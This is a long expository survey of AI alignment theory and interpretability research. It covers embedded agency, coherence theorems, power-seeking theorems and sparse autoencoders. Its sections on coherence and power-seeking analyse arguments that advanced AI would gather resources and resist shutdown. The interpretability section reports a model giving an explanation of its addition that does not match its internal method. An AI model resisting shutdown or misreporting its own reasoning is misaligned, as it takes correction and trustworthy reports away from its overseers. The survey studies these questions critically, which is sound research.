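Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, which first appeared as a series of online posts in 2018, survey the problems that remained. They compare two characters. Alexei plays a video game from the outside and can hold the whole game in his head. Emmy lives in the world she is trying to change, which is much bigger than she is and consists of the same material. AIXI resembles Alexei, but any real AI system is in Emmy's position. Demski and Garrabrant divide her difficulties into four areas:

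- Decision theory: how to compare possible actions when the agent's own choice is just another fact about the world.
- Embedded world-models: how to reason about a world too large to fit inside the agent.
- Robust delegation: how to create a more intelligent successor that still serves the original agent's goals.
- Subsystem alignment: how to avoid creating internal parts that work towards goals of their own.

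A simple choice between a $5 bill and a $10 bill shows how strange the problems of decision theory can be. An agent wants as much money as possible and knows its own program. The program searches for proofs of statements of the form "if I take the $5, I get *x*, and if I take the $10, I get *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the $5. Otherwise it takes the $10.

Let P be the statement "if I take the $5, I get $5, and if I take the $10, I get $0". Suppose P had a proof. The agent would find it and take the $5, which would make the first half of P true. The second half would also be true, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true when its condition is false. So a proof of P would make P true, and the agent's own logical system can prove this. By Löb's theorem, a system that can prove "a proof of P would make P true" can also prove P. So P has a proof,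 and an agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the $5.

Each step in this reasoning is logically valid. The agent fails because it can prove things about its own choice, which leaves the question "what if I chose differently?" without a sensible answer. More thinking does not help, and Demski and Garrabrant had no general solution.

Researchers have since made progress on versions of AIXI that can treat themselves as part of the world. In 2015 MIRI researchers proposed reflective oracles, imaginary devices that answer questions about what programs will do, even programs that consult the same device. An agent with such an oracle can include agents like itself among its hypotheses. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, consider this an excellent approach, partly because a computer can approximate the agent better and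 better over time. Its serious limitation is that it still assumes unlimited computing power. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) applies related methods to groups of agents that must predict one another.

Wyeth and Hutter also examined a more direct repair, in which AIXI predicts its own actions the same way it predicts its observations. They proved that if an adversary chooses the actions, this agent may never learn to predict a world that repeats each action back to it. They do not know whether it would also fail when it chooses its own actions.

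In 2020 MIRI reported that a separate line of research, most of it unpublished, had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would give priority to policy and public communication, because its leaders thought alignment research was very unlikely to succeed in time. Its agent foundations team left later that year. The change in priorities was mostly about time, so it is weak evidence about whether a theory exists. The research results are somewhat more informative. About a decade of work by a small group produced an impressive theory of belief but nothing comparable for action, so a full theory is at least hard to find.

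### The argument from vitalism

Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, still think people could eventually understand intelligence. They make the case in *Intelligence Isn't Ineffable*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They first argue that people have often mistaken things they did not yet understand for things nobody could understand. The standard example is vitalism. In 1903 the physicist Lord Kelvin wrote that biologists were again accepting "something beyond mere gravitational, chemical, and physical forces" in living things, but biochemists later explained life without it.

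This is a good reply to anyone who thinks minds are beyond science, but few sceptics about a clean theory think that. They expect the explanation to be long. The defeat of vitalism doesn't count against them, because the biology that replaced it also needs a long description, including the 64 entries of the genetic code and the separate genetic switches for a fly's stripes. Some claims of impossibility have also been proved, including the claim that no program can decide which statements of arithmetic are provable.

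Yudkowsky and Soares have a stronger argument from the range of things people can do. Bees have brains specialised for building hives and cannot build dams, but humans, whose brains evolved when people were chipping handaxes, have designed nuclear reactors. Evolution cannot have prepared a separate mental tool for designing reactors, so people must have some general ability. This counts heavily against a toolbox that contains only innate tools. It counts less against Hanson's toolbox, since reactor designers rely on centuries of accumulated knowledge. The argument gives much more support to a short theory of how people learn than to a short theory of what their minds contain afterwards.

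Another of their examples is an amnesiac who tells the same joke every time a nurse comes in. The repetition suggests that a stable process in the brain produces the joke, and that scientists could in principle trace it. But a stable process need not be simple. A phone book gives the same number every time someone looks up a name, even though no simple rule generates the numbers.

Yudkowsky and Soares also point to progress already made. Solomonoff's weights give a precise meaning to "simple", and engineers fully understood Deep Blue, the program that beat Kasparov at chess. But the meaning of "simple" depends on the reference machine. Deep Blue judged positions using thousands of separate features, which shows that people can understand a system without having a short theory of it.

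*Is intelligence understandable in principle?*, a companion page, answers "Probably". It accepts that a language model such as ChatGPT may have no complete short description, because the machinery behind one behaviour could be spread across a thousand places in the network. It compares this to a burning log. People may never be able to predict which fragment of wood will become the first ember to float away, but they understand fire well enough to start, control and use it.

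The comparison is fair, but a theory of fire has the same limitation as the gas law when safety depends on a single event, such as one ember burning down a house.

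## The dispute over realism about rationality, 2018 to 2026

Much of MIRI's research rested on the hope that mathematics can describe intelligence exactly. In a 2018 essay, Richard Ngo explained why he did not share this hope and called the outlook behind it "realism about rationality". His comparison of momentum with evolutionary fitness comes from this essay.

Ngo thought intelligence was more like fitness than momentum. Momentum is mass times velocity, and physicists can prove exact results about it. Biologists have no similar equation for calculating an animal's fitness from its basic traits, because fitness depends on the animal's whole body, its genes and its surroundings. White fur, for example, hides a hare on snow but exposes it on grass. Brains are messy, and so are neural networks, the closest imitation of them so far. Ngo did count people's ability to cope with many problems their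 ancestors never met as evidence for realism. But an animal can also do well in a new environment, and that doesn't make its fitness any easier to write down as an equation.

Ngo was especially sceptical of extrapolation. Treating people as consistent agents with beliefs and goals is often useful, but some researchers go further and imagine a far more intelligent agent with the same goals, or base morality on what such an agent would want. Ngo asked whether this was like using Newtonian physics instead of relativity, which works except in extreme cases, or like cavemen using their physical intuitions to reason about outer space. A friend told him that accepting contradictory moral intuitions was like accepting that 51 is prime, and that the contradiction would break his thinking if someone scaled up his brain. Ngo replied that there might be no canonical way to scale him up. He later compared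 perfect rationality to perfect fitness, which makes no sense even to people who understand fitness well.

### Is a theory like evolution good enough?

Abram Demski, who co-wrote *Embedded Agency*, agreed that rationality is closer to fitness than to momentum, but still thought agent foundations was worthwhile. The theory of evolution explains a great deal about animals even though nobody can calculate their fitness from their traits, and biologists have built further theories on it, such as kin selection. Demski wanted a similar theory of minds. Demski also thought safety doesn't require exact predictions. Computer security experts usually have no precise model of an attacker, so they look for an argument that depends on few assumptions, all very likely.

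Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, replied that people can build long chains of inference only on very precise theories. Programmers can write a search engine without thinking about logic gates, because the gates do almost exactly what the theory predicts. Suppose a conclusion takes ten steps and the errors are independent. If each step is right 99.9% of the time, the conclusion is right 99% of the time, but if each step is right 90% of the time, the conclusion is right only 35% of the time.

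An imprecise theory can still support conclusions that are only a few steps of inference away. For example, anyone who understands natural selection can infer that overusing antibiotics will breed resistant bacteria. But MIRI, as Shah understood it, hoped that a theory of agents would change how people do machine learning, and that this would eventually lead to safe AI. Shah thought this was too many steps for an imprecise theory to support. He was more optimistic about research on existing AI systems, where even an imprecise idea applies directly.

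One commenter thought this standard was too strict, since people had built countries and companies on theories of liberty and management that were nothing like physics. Computers also keep working when a few transistors fail, because engineers allow for failures. A theory of agents with known margins of error might similarly support several further steps. Shah doubted that the margins would be narrow enough to be useful. Demski was pessimistic about finding a theory in time, but expected attempts to align AI without one to fail. So they disagreed partly about minds and partly about how dangerous it is to proceed by experiment.

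Vanessa Kosoy, who works on mathematical theories of learning agents, defended realism more directly. She argued that a general theory can be much simpler than the things it covers, as a theory of planets is simpler than a full description of Earth. Human brains contain many evolutionary accidents, but in her view a theory of intelligence can leave them out.

A sceptic answered with the example of multiplying two *n* × *n* matrices. The obvious method takes about *n*³ steps. Better methods take about *n*^2.8 or *n*^2.4 steps but are progressively more complicated, and the sceptic suggested that better minds might be too. Kosoy replied that the obvious method is good enough if the running time only has to grow no faster than some power of *n*. A theory of reasonably efficient intelligence might therefore be short. But AI developers compete on efficiency, so they could build the more complicated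 systems.

### From coherence to dangerous goals

Realists also used "coherence theorems" to predict how advanced AI would behave. Writers on AI safety use this name for results that connect consistent preferences with a utility function, or inconsistent preferences with a sure loss. The argument starts from the premise that any agent that doesn't act like an expected-utility maximiser will sometimes choose a dominated strategy, which is worse than an available alternative in some way the agent cares about and better in none. A sufficiently advanced AI would avoid such strategies, so it would act like an expected-utility maximiser. It would then probably gather resources and resist shutdown, because both help with almost any goal.

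Shah, in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior* (2018), objected that any behaviour maximises some utility function. For example, a broken robot whose arm jerks about maximises the function that assigns 1 to the exact sequence of movements the arm makes and 0 to every other sequence, but nobody would say that the robot has a goal. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* explains that every history of behaviour is consistent with coherence for this reason.

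Some critics wanted to rule out such artificial functions, for example by letting utility depend only on the state of the world, not on how that state came about. Shah agreed that the theory has content if we know what a system would do in every possible situation. But he maintained that coherence arguments do not imply danger without further assumptions about the world or about which utility functions are allowed.

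Ronny Fernandez, in *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, called Shah's argument technically sound but thought it missed an important connection between coherence and goals. Description length is one way to connect the two. A twitching robot's utility function has to list every jerk of the arm, so it is as long as a record of the behaviour itself. A chess program's utility function takes one line (1 for a win, ½ for a draw, 0 for a loss) and helps predict thousands of moves. If a short utility function predicts most of what an AI does, calling the AI a maximiser is informative. The axioms don't establish that advanced AI will have such a function.

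Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argued that the arguments still give reason to expect pressure on AI systems towards goal-directed behaviour. An agent with inconsistent goals wastes effort by its own standards, so the agent and its builders both have reason to remove the inconsistencies. This is plausible, but one critic replied that it does not close the original gap, because a better argument that AI will be a maximiser adds nothing if every agent already counts as one.

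### The egg and the wedding album

The philosopher Elliott Thornley attacked the argument's first premise in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023). He checked the theorems that people had cited for the premise and found that none of them proves it. The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem connects the four axioms to a utility function but does not concern losses. Dutch book arguments do concern losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive. Money pumps are supposed to supply the missing proof, but they require assumptions about how agents behave. In 2022 the philosopher Johan Gustafsson published a money pump for each axiom, but the ones for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness.

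Completeness is therefore crucial, and Thornley doubts that advanced AI must satisfy it. Suppose someone cannot choose between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. If they were exactly indifferent, adding a dollar to the egg would make them prefer it. But they might still be unable to choose between the album and the egg plus a dollar. Thornley calls this a preferential gap, and completeness rules it out.

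A dealer can try to exploit the gap. The person starts with the egg and a dollar, and the dealer offers the album in exchange for both. The person accepts, since they don't prefer what they have. The dealer then offers the egg alone for the album, and the person accepts again. They have lost a dollar, although neither trade went against their preferences.

But their preferences didn't require them to accept either trade. They can follow a policy of never choosing anything worse than an option they have already turned down. After giving up the egg and the dollar for the album, they would refuse to trade the album for the egg alone.

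Thornley proves that this policy never makes people act against their preferences, as long as their strict preferences are transitive and they can foresee the trades. Suppose someone has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy would make them act against their preferences if it ruled out Y for being worse than X and left them with Z, which is worse than Y. By transitivity, Z would then also be worse than X, so a person who foresaw this choice would have kept X.

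A commenter objected to the title of *There are no coherence theorems*, arguing that the theorems are real and obviously relevant to coherence. Thornley answered that he was using earlier writers' definition. The commenter also considered completeness a reasonable assumption, and asked for a realistic example of a powerful, useful AI with incomplete preferences. Others suggested an AI that copies human values, including their gaps, or one that does nothing whenever a situation is too unlike its training.

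Thornley's policy also makes incomplete preferences hard to detect. After the first trade, the person acts as if the album were better than the egg, so an observer who saw only these trades could fit a utility function to them. The gap could still matter for safety, because an AI with a preferential gap between running and shutting down might have no reason to spend resources on staying switched on. Thornley has shown that an AI can avoid money pumps without closing such gaps. Whether training would produce an AI that has them is a separate question.

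### What the power-seeking theorems proved

The claim that most goals give an agent reason to seek power has a mathematical version, which makes it a good test of how much a clean theory of ideal agents can predict. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, considered an agent that moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward that depends on the state. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that earns as much reward as possible. They defined the power of a state *s* as

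POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × E[V\*(*s*) − R(*s*)].

V\*(*s*) is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, with each step's reward discounted by a further factor of γ. R(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* now, which the agent can't change, and E is the average over many reward functions. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, a dead end has a power of 1/2. A state where the agent can either stay or move permanently to one other state has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers.

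The theorems concern what is optimal for "most" reward functions. Suppose an agent wants the highest long-run average reward and will end up permanently in one of three states: switched off, in the kitchen or in the garden. The rewards 1, 2 and 3 can be assigned to these states in six ways. Being switched off gets the highest reward in only two of them, so the optimal policy avoids shutdown in the other four.

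Turner and colleagues proved that something similar holds however the rewards are chosen, if the environment has the right symmetries. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) restates one of the results: if the options available from one state include a copy of those available from another, the first state has at least as much power for most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, a player who dies at once can reach only one ending, while a player who survives can reach thousands. So most reward functions favour staying alive, including those unrelated to the game's usual score.

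In a follow-up, *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli raised the guaranteed share of rearrangements from a half to three quarters in one simple example. They suggested that as few as one in a million reward functions might favour Pac-Man dying immediately.

These proofs count reward functions, but developers don't pick reward functions at random. One critic imagined a game that lasts up to a million turns and rewards the player only for quitting on one particular turn. At turn 436, playing on earns more under nearly all such reward functions, but a developer who wants an agent to quit then can reward it for doing so. Turner and colleagues acknowledged that designers try to choose good rewards, but thought it might be hard to find ones that don't encourage power-seeking. They also noted that real agents rarely see the whole state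 of the world or act optimally. Thorstad's *What power seeking theorems do not show* raises five challenges to using such theorems to argue that AI may soon threaten humanity's survival.

Turner came to see a deeper problem. The theorems describe a policy that is optimal for a reward function, whereas training uses rewards to adjust a network's weights. The resulting network need not have reward as its goal, just as a child in shard theory comes to value friends and juice instead. Turner describes reward as "chiseling cognition into the agent's network" in a passage that *Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)* quotes and largely endorses. Turner added a footnote to the first paper warning that it assumes reward functions describe a trained agent's goals reasonably well. Longterm Wiki's *Turner et al. formal results* reproduces the footnote. The assumption is roughly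 true of a chess program rewarded only for winning, but not of every system.

Turner also admitted to a critic who had called the study of optimal policies misguided that the critic was right and that he had made a serious error in not listening. The 2022 paper relies on a weaker condition, that changing some parameter can redirect a decision-maker from one outcome to another. It therefore covers agents that settle for a good enough option, and even agents that minimise utility. Turner thinks the result might apply to realistic training, but he was reluctant to publicise it because he had come to think the usual worries about utility maximisation were subtly misguided.

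One reply to Turner is that developers often use algorithms that provably approach the optimal policy if they run long enough, so knowing what that policy would do is useful. Some AI systems also plan ahead to maximise the reward they predict, and the theorems probably describe these better than systems that merely learned from reward. Even so, nobody has established how far a network can be from optimal before the theorems' conclusions fail.

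### Theory without experiments

Experiments could in principle settle how well such theorems apply to real systems. But in *Agent foundations*, Altair describes the work as reading mathematics, pacing around and trying to prove theorems, and finds it hard to see how an experiment would help. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to study it would be too dangerous. Altair thinks a lifetime of contact with people provides enough data about agents. In Altair's view, researchers also know the mathematics of computation and how learning algorithms start out, but don't understand the consequences.

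Altair cites the theory of computation as a precedent. People designed general-purpose programming languages before they had machines to run them, and worked out much of the theory of quantum computing before anyone built a quantum computer. Similarly, nuclear physicists got chain reactions mostly right on the first try.

The critic who called computation a rare case of successful formalisation objects that Altair, by taking computation as the model, assumes that agency is another of the successes. The critic adds that elegant mathematics rarely finds a practical use, and people hear only about the exceptions. We can study humans and current AI models to find out in which respects they behave like agents. If a theory explains nothing about either, it is hard to see why it would apply to the first powerful AI.

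Another commenter defended armchair work with a list that included Einstein's thought experiments, information theory, and Schrödinger's prediction that an irregular crystal carries hereditary information. Most experiments also produce nothing useful, so a fair comparison must consider how valuable the successes are. The critic answered that scientists accepted such ideas only after checking them against observations. The comma-free code in biology supports this answer, because it was as elegant as anything on the list and only an experiment showed that it was wrong.

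A commenter also corrected Altair's claim that Turing developed the theory of computation to build better computers. The commenter pointed out that Turing was answering a question in pure mathematics, whether a mechanical procedure could decide which statements are provable, and Altair admitted to being unsure. The correction weakens the analogy a little, because Turing had a precise question that a proof could settle, while researchers in agent foundations are still looking for the right mathematical objects.

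One commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, which physicists have struggled to test because it concerns conditions they can't reproduce. Altair rejected the comparison, saying the aim was a theory with testable predictions about current and near-future systems. After more than three years, Altair did not yet have such a theory and expected to need a few more. This is a fair defence of early-stage research, but it gives outsiders no way to tell whether the research is on the right track.

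Some formal theories already suggest experiments. Cole Wyeth, who has worked with Hutter on AIXI, had predicted that language models would be fairly good at predicting sequences generated according to Solomonoff's weights, without special training. He reported that they apparently are, but called the evidence very loose. Another participant thought agents might resemble complex systems, where mathematicians can prove some neat results but have to observe or simulate much of the behaviour. *Agent foundations paradigmatizing in math and science*, a response from November 2025, concluded from the discussion that people had not settled what kind of subject agent foundations is.

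### Ngo's coalitions

Ngo said in the same discussion that he had changed his mind dramatically and now held a view very close to the realism he had criticised. He thought people should treat even sociology and ethics much more like physics. Earlier in 2025, after leaving OpenAI, he had sketched his own theory, called coalitional agency.

Ngo thinks that expected utility theory works well for single decisions but badly for agents that learn new concepts and habits over time. He thinks active inference, Friston's account of action, better explains how goals and beliefs develop together, but as he understands it, the theory doesn't describe conflicts between goals within one agent. He proposes that an agent consists of subagents that compete and cooperate, each made of smaller subagents. He wants a "scale-free" theory, one that applies equally to parts of a mind, whole people, companies and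 countries. Minsky had also described minds as societies of smaller agents, but Ngo hopes to make the idea mathematically precise.

An example with cake shows why he doesn't simply combine the subagents into one utility maximiser. Alice and Bob each want as much cake as possible. Under standard assumptions, if they merge into a single maximiser, its utility must be a weighted average of theirs:

U = *w* × (Alice's cakes) + (1 − *w*) × (Bob's cakes).

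If there are ten cakes and *w* is 0.51, giving them all to Alice is worth 5.1, splitting them equally is worth 5, and giving them all to Bob is worth 4.9, so Alice gets everything. If *w* is 0.49, Bob gets everything. At 0.5, every division is equally good, and the smallest bribe can change the outcome. No weight makes the merged agent prefer an equal split. Tossing a coin would be fair, but an expected-utility maximiser can never prefer a coin toss to both of its possible results. The loser would also have a reason to break the agreement.

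People solve this problem by letting one person cut the cake and the other choose a piece. Each does best by following the procedure honestly, even if neither knows what the other wants. Ngo thinks the parts of a mind need procedures with this property. They could form predictions through a betting market, like the one in logical induction. They could choose actions through an auction in which each subagent bids for the right to carry out its plan and collect the reward. A subagent would lose by bidding more than the reward it expects. They could settle questions of value by drawing one ballot at random, so a goal with 30% of the votes would win 30% of the time. Ngo conjectures that utility maximisers bargaining over how to make joint decisions would often arrive at a system like this.

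Ngo described these ideas as half-formed, and the conjecture has no proof. He had complained that shard theory was not yet a hypothesis, and coalitional agency is at a similarly early stage. Still, it suggests how both sides of the dispute could be partly right, since the rules subagents bargain by might be short even if a list of what they want is very long.

### Realists and pluralists

In *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research*, Oldenburg, Dhar and Søgaard (2025) argue that AI research as a whole is similarly divided. The researchers they call realists think intelligence is a single capacity that systems have to different degrees. Hutter's theory is one of their examples of realism, because its intelligence score makes sense only if success in one world can be weighed against success in another.

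Pluralists think there are many kinds of intelligence and no common scale. Desert ants find their way home by keeping track of the distance and direction they have walked, which works well on open sand but would fail in a forest. A realist would say that ants and people solve the same navigation problem in different ways, and a pluralist would answer that only an outside observer sees a shared problem. Against pluralism, Oldenburg and colleagues point out that if every strategy that helps a species survive counts as intelligent, the word no longer distinguishes anything.

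Realists and pluralists read the same results differently. As larger language models improved steadily at many tasks, researchers at Microsoft saw signs of general intelligence in GPT-4, a 2023 model. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell had already warned against treating narrow successes as first steps towards general intelligence, quoting a comparison with a monkey that climbs a tree and claims progress towards the Moon. Realists also treated GPT-4's weakness at planning as an engineering problem, while pluralists took such failures as signs of a fundamental limit. Later models plan much better, which favours the realists on that point. But a system can become competent at many tasks by learning either one general method or many special ones, and its scores alone don't show which it has learned.

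These assumptions also affect how researchers approach safety. Realists tend to worry about a single superintelligent system, look for alignment methods that work everywhere, and support rules based on a model's general capabilities. Pluralists pay more attention to harms in particular settings, such as courts and workplaces, and prefer separate rules for each use. Oldenburg and colleagues base this description on published research, not a survey, and they describe a spectrum with many researchers between the two positions. For example, a researcher may believe that all intelligence has one underlying process but still test each ability separately because nobody has a practical way to measure the whole.

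## What interpretability found inside trained networks, 2020 to 2026

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability study the inside of a network to work out how it gets its answers, which test scores don't show. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues, then at OpenAI, described "circuits" in networks that classify images. A circuit is a group of connected neurons that together do a recognisable job, such as detecting curves. Researchers have since looked for circuits in many other networks, and the results have been much tidier in some than in others.

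### Addition on a circle

The cleanest finding comes from a one-layer transformer, a tiny relative of today's language models. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it to add numbers modulo 113 in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. In this arithmetic, numbers wrap round after 112, as hours do after 12, so 100 + 20 = 7. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 (113 × 113) possible sums. It soon got all of these right but did badly on the rest, so it had only memorised the training sums. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other 70% rose to nearly 100%.

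By then the network was adding by rotation. It represented each number as an angle, stored the angle's sine and cosine, and combined them with two identities from school trigonometry:

cos(*x* + *y*) = cos *x* cos *y* − sin *x* sin *y*

sin(*x* + *y*) = sin *x* cos *y* + cos *x* sin *y*.

On a 12-hour clock, for example, each hour is 30°, so 10 becomes 300°, with a cosine of 0.5 and a sine of −0.87, and 3 becomes 90°, with a cosine of 0 and a sine of 1. The identities give a cosine of 0.5 × 0 + 0.87 × 1 = 0.87 and a sine of −0.87 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5 for the total. These are the cosine and sine of 30°, or 1 o'clock, which is the correct sum of 10 and 3. The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of its angular distance from this total, so 1 o'clock scores 1, 2 o'clock scores 0.87 and 7 o'clock scores −1.

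With 113 numbers, neighbouring answers on one circle have almost the same score. The network therefore used five circles, on which adding 1 means turning by 14, 35, 41, 42 or 52 steps, where each step is 1/113 of a full turn. On the 14-step circle, an answer that is wrong by 8 lands next to the correct one, because 8 × 14 = 112, one step short of a full turn, and it scores 0.998. On the 35-step circle, the same wrong answer lands almost opposite the correct one and scores −0.99. If all five circles count equally, the correct answer scores 5 in total and this wrong one scores 1.4.

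Nanda and colleagues checked this account by altering the network. Removing the five frequencies reduced its performance to chance, while removing the other 95% slightly improved it. They also replaced the network's output scores with a short description of them, a weighted sum of five cosines, and the error on unseen sums fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸.

The rotation mechanism had been growing gradually while the network still relied on memorised answers. Accuracy jumped only after weight decay, a penalty on large weights, had removed the memorised answers. Without such a penalty, the late jump did not happen.

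### Clocks and pizzas

Similar networks can learn different methods for the same task. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained networks on addition modulo 59. Some had ordinary attention, the mechanism a transformer uses to combine information from different parts of its input. A network of this kind used rotation, which they call the clock method. Rotation requires multiplying the two inputs, which attention can do. A network with its attention held constant could not easily multiply, and it learned a different method.

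It averaged the two points on the circle and worked out the answer from the direction of the midpoint. On the 12-hour clock, the midpoint of 10 and 3 lies in the direction of 15°, and doubling that gives 30°, or 1 o'clock. All pairs that add up to 1 have midpoints on the same line through the centre, and the points nearest to that line form two opposite slices, as in a pizza. The scores for an answer *c* are

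clock: cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*))

pizza: |cos(*w*(*a* − *b*)/2)| × cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)),

where *w* is the angle of one step. The extra factor in the pizza method shrinks as the two numbers approach opposite sides of the circle. For 10 + 3 it is only 0.26. For 9 + 3 and 10 + 4 the midpoint is the exact centre, so the method can't tell 12 from 2.

When Zhong and colleagues isolated one of this network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variation in its scores and the clock formula about 75%. A single circle gave the right answer 32.8% of the time, but three together reached 91.4%, because pairs that are opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. Other networks used several imperfect copies of the pizza method at once, or methods without circles. Small changes in a network's width or the strength of its attention could switch it between the pizza and clock methods.

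Whether these are different algorithms depends on the level of description. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both carry out an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem, a result about recovering a number from its remainders. Each circle narrows the answer to a few candidates, and the circles together single out one. That helps to explain why networks can learn the task at all. But predicting a particular network's mistakes still requires knowing which method it uses, because only the pizza method has trouble with opposite numbers.

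### How language models add

Language models learn arithmetic incidentally, from general text, and their methods look less tidy. *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin et al., 2024) found a "bag of heuristics" rather than a general algorithm or a table of memorised answers. A small share of the neurons each respond to some numerical pattern and boost the answers that fit it. One neuron near the end of a network, for example, responds to results between 4 and 6 and boosts "5", "005" and "05".

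For 47 + 38, one neuron might boost every answer from 80 to 90 and another might boost answers that end in 5, so 85 gets both boosts. Together, such neurons usually pick the right answer, though no single one is reliable. Switching off the neurons that matched a sum hurt the model's accuracy on that sum much more than switching off other neurons.

In 2025 researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the network estimated a sum near 92. Another used only the last digits and determined that a number ending in 6 plus one ending in 9 ends in 5. The two paths combined to give 95. This method works for any sum as long as the rough estimate is off by less than 5, so it is fairly close to an algorithm, and there is no sharp line between an algorithm and a bag of heuristics.

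When the researchers asked the model how it got 95, it described the schoolbook method of adding the ones and carrying. It presumably learned that explanation from human writing, separately from learning how to add. *Automated interp Research Agenda* (2026) likewise warns that a model's written reasoning is not a reliable guide to what happens inside it.

### Superposition and sparse autoencoders

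Single neurons in a language model rarely represent only one thing. In a small model, Anthropic found a neuron that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more features (recognisable properties of its input) than it has neurons by assigning each feature a direction across many neurons.

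Suppose two neurons have to represent three features, and each feature is an arrow in the plane, 120° from the others. When only the first feature is present, measuring along its arrow gives 1, and measuring along the other two gives −0.5, which the network can round up to 0. When the first two are present together, the measurements are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so both features seem half as strong as they are. The scheme therefore works well if features rarely occur together. Thousands of neurons have room for a huge number of nearly perpendicular arrows, so the features interfere with each other much less.

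Olah (2023), in *Interpretability Dreams*, who was by then at Anthropic, described resolving superposition as the focus of the group's research. Their main tool was the sparse autoencoder, a second network that tries to recover the features. It takes the first network's activations **x** (the values of its neurons at one moment), converts them into a long list of features *h* of which few are active, and reconstructs the activations from the list. Training minimises

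|**x** − **x̂**|² + λ Σ *h*ᵢ,

where **x̂** is the reconstruction and λ sets the price of each active feature. In 2024 Anthropic used this method to extract up to 34 million features from Claude 3 Sonnet. One of them stood for the Golden Gate Bridge, and when the researchers amplified it, the model brought up the bridge in nearly every conversation.

Later results made it doubtful that these features were the natural parts of a language model, as they had first seemed. In 2025 Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose trained sparse autoencoders with about 131,000 features on the same part of Llama 3 8B, a model from Meta, changing only the random starting numbers. Only 30% of the features appeared in both runs. An autoencoder that simply discovered the network's own parts should find roughly the same ones every time. *Automated interp Research Agenda* adds that people can't interpret all the features,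 and suggests that researchers may need a different basis for describing what networks compute.

Circuits have a similar problem. Also in 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues trained very small networks on simple logical functions and searched exhaustively for explanations. They found that several circuits could reproduce a network's behaviour and a single circuit could have several interpretations. *Paper Digest* (2026) describes a larger case, in which the last few layers alone of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones contained 3,209 valid circuits. Training the network to make fewer errors reduced the number of explanations only modestly.

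Many different explanations can fit the same network. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Ayonrinde and Jaburi argue that networks nevertheless contain implicit explanations that people can extract, and that how closely an explanation fits a network is well defined. More experiments might rule out some of the rival explanations, since two circuits that agree on every handwritten digit may disagree on other images. The choice of explanation matters for safety because the rivals make different predictions about inputs that nobody has tried.

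### Compact proofs

Jason Gross and colleagues graded explanations more strictly by turning them into proofs. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), they trained one-layer transformers to output the largest number in a list, then proved lower bounds on how often the networks were right.

For lists of four whole numbers between 0 and 63, there are 64⁴, or nearly 17 million, possible inputs. Running the network on all of them proves its exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how it works, but this would be infeasible for a language model. Someone who knows that the network pays most attention to the largest number and then copies it can save a lot of work. In the ideal case, they would need to check only that the larger number gets more attention in each of the 2,016 possible pairs, and that the network copies each of the 64 numbers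 correctly.

*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a program that takes the network and an explanation and returns a worst-case bound. If the explanation is wrong, the bound is still valid but too low to be useful. A shorter proof indicates a simpler explanation, and a tighter bound indicates a more accurate one. Gross and colleagues found preliminary evidence that understanding the network shortens proofs.

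Real networks also contain small leftovers that fit no explanation, which Gross and colleagues call "structureless errors". Suppose 100 leftover terms can each change a score by up to 0.1 in either direction. A proof has to allow for all of them pushing the score the same way, for a total of 10. If their directions are random, the total will typically be about 1. When the correct answer leads by 3 points, the network is nearly always right, but the proof can't show this. These errors also compound from one step of a calculation to the next.

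This matters for the hope of proving AI systems safe. Even a perfectly reliable network may have no short proof of its reliability, because nobody can summarise all its parts. The networks in this study were tiny, and the proofs revealed nothing qualitatively new about them. Gross and colleagues suggested that replacing worst-case guarantees with heuristic ones about the typical case might help.

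### Estimates instead of proofs

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that Paul Christiano founded, wants to estimate how a network will behave by reasoning from its weights. It would treat whatever that reasoning doesn't explain as random unless there is a reason not to.

The Alignment Research Center's (ARC) *Competing with sampling* gives an example of why this could help. Suppose a model's output is catastrophic only if three conditions hold at once, each with a probability of one in a million. If they are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸. Testers would need about 10¹⁸ random inputs to measure this directly, but only about three million to measure the conditions separately. But a hidden common cause could make the conditions occur together, as in the earlier example of redundant safety components. ARC therefore wants to establish independence by analyzing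 the network's structure.

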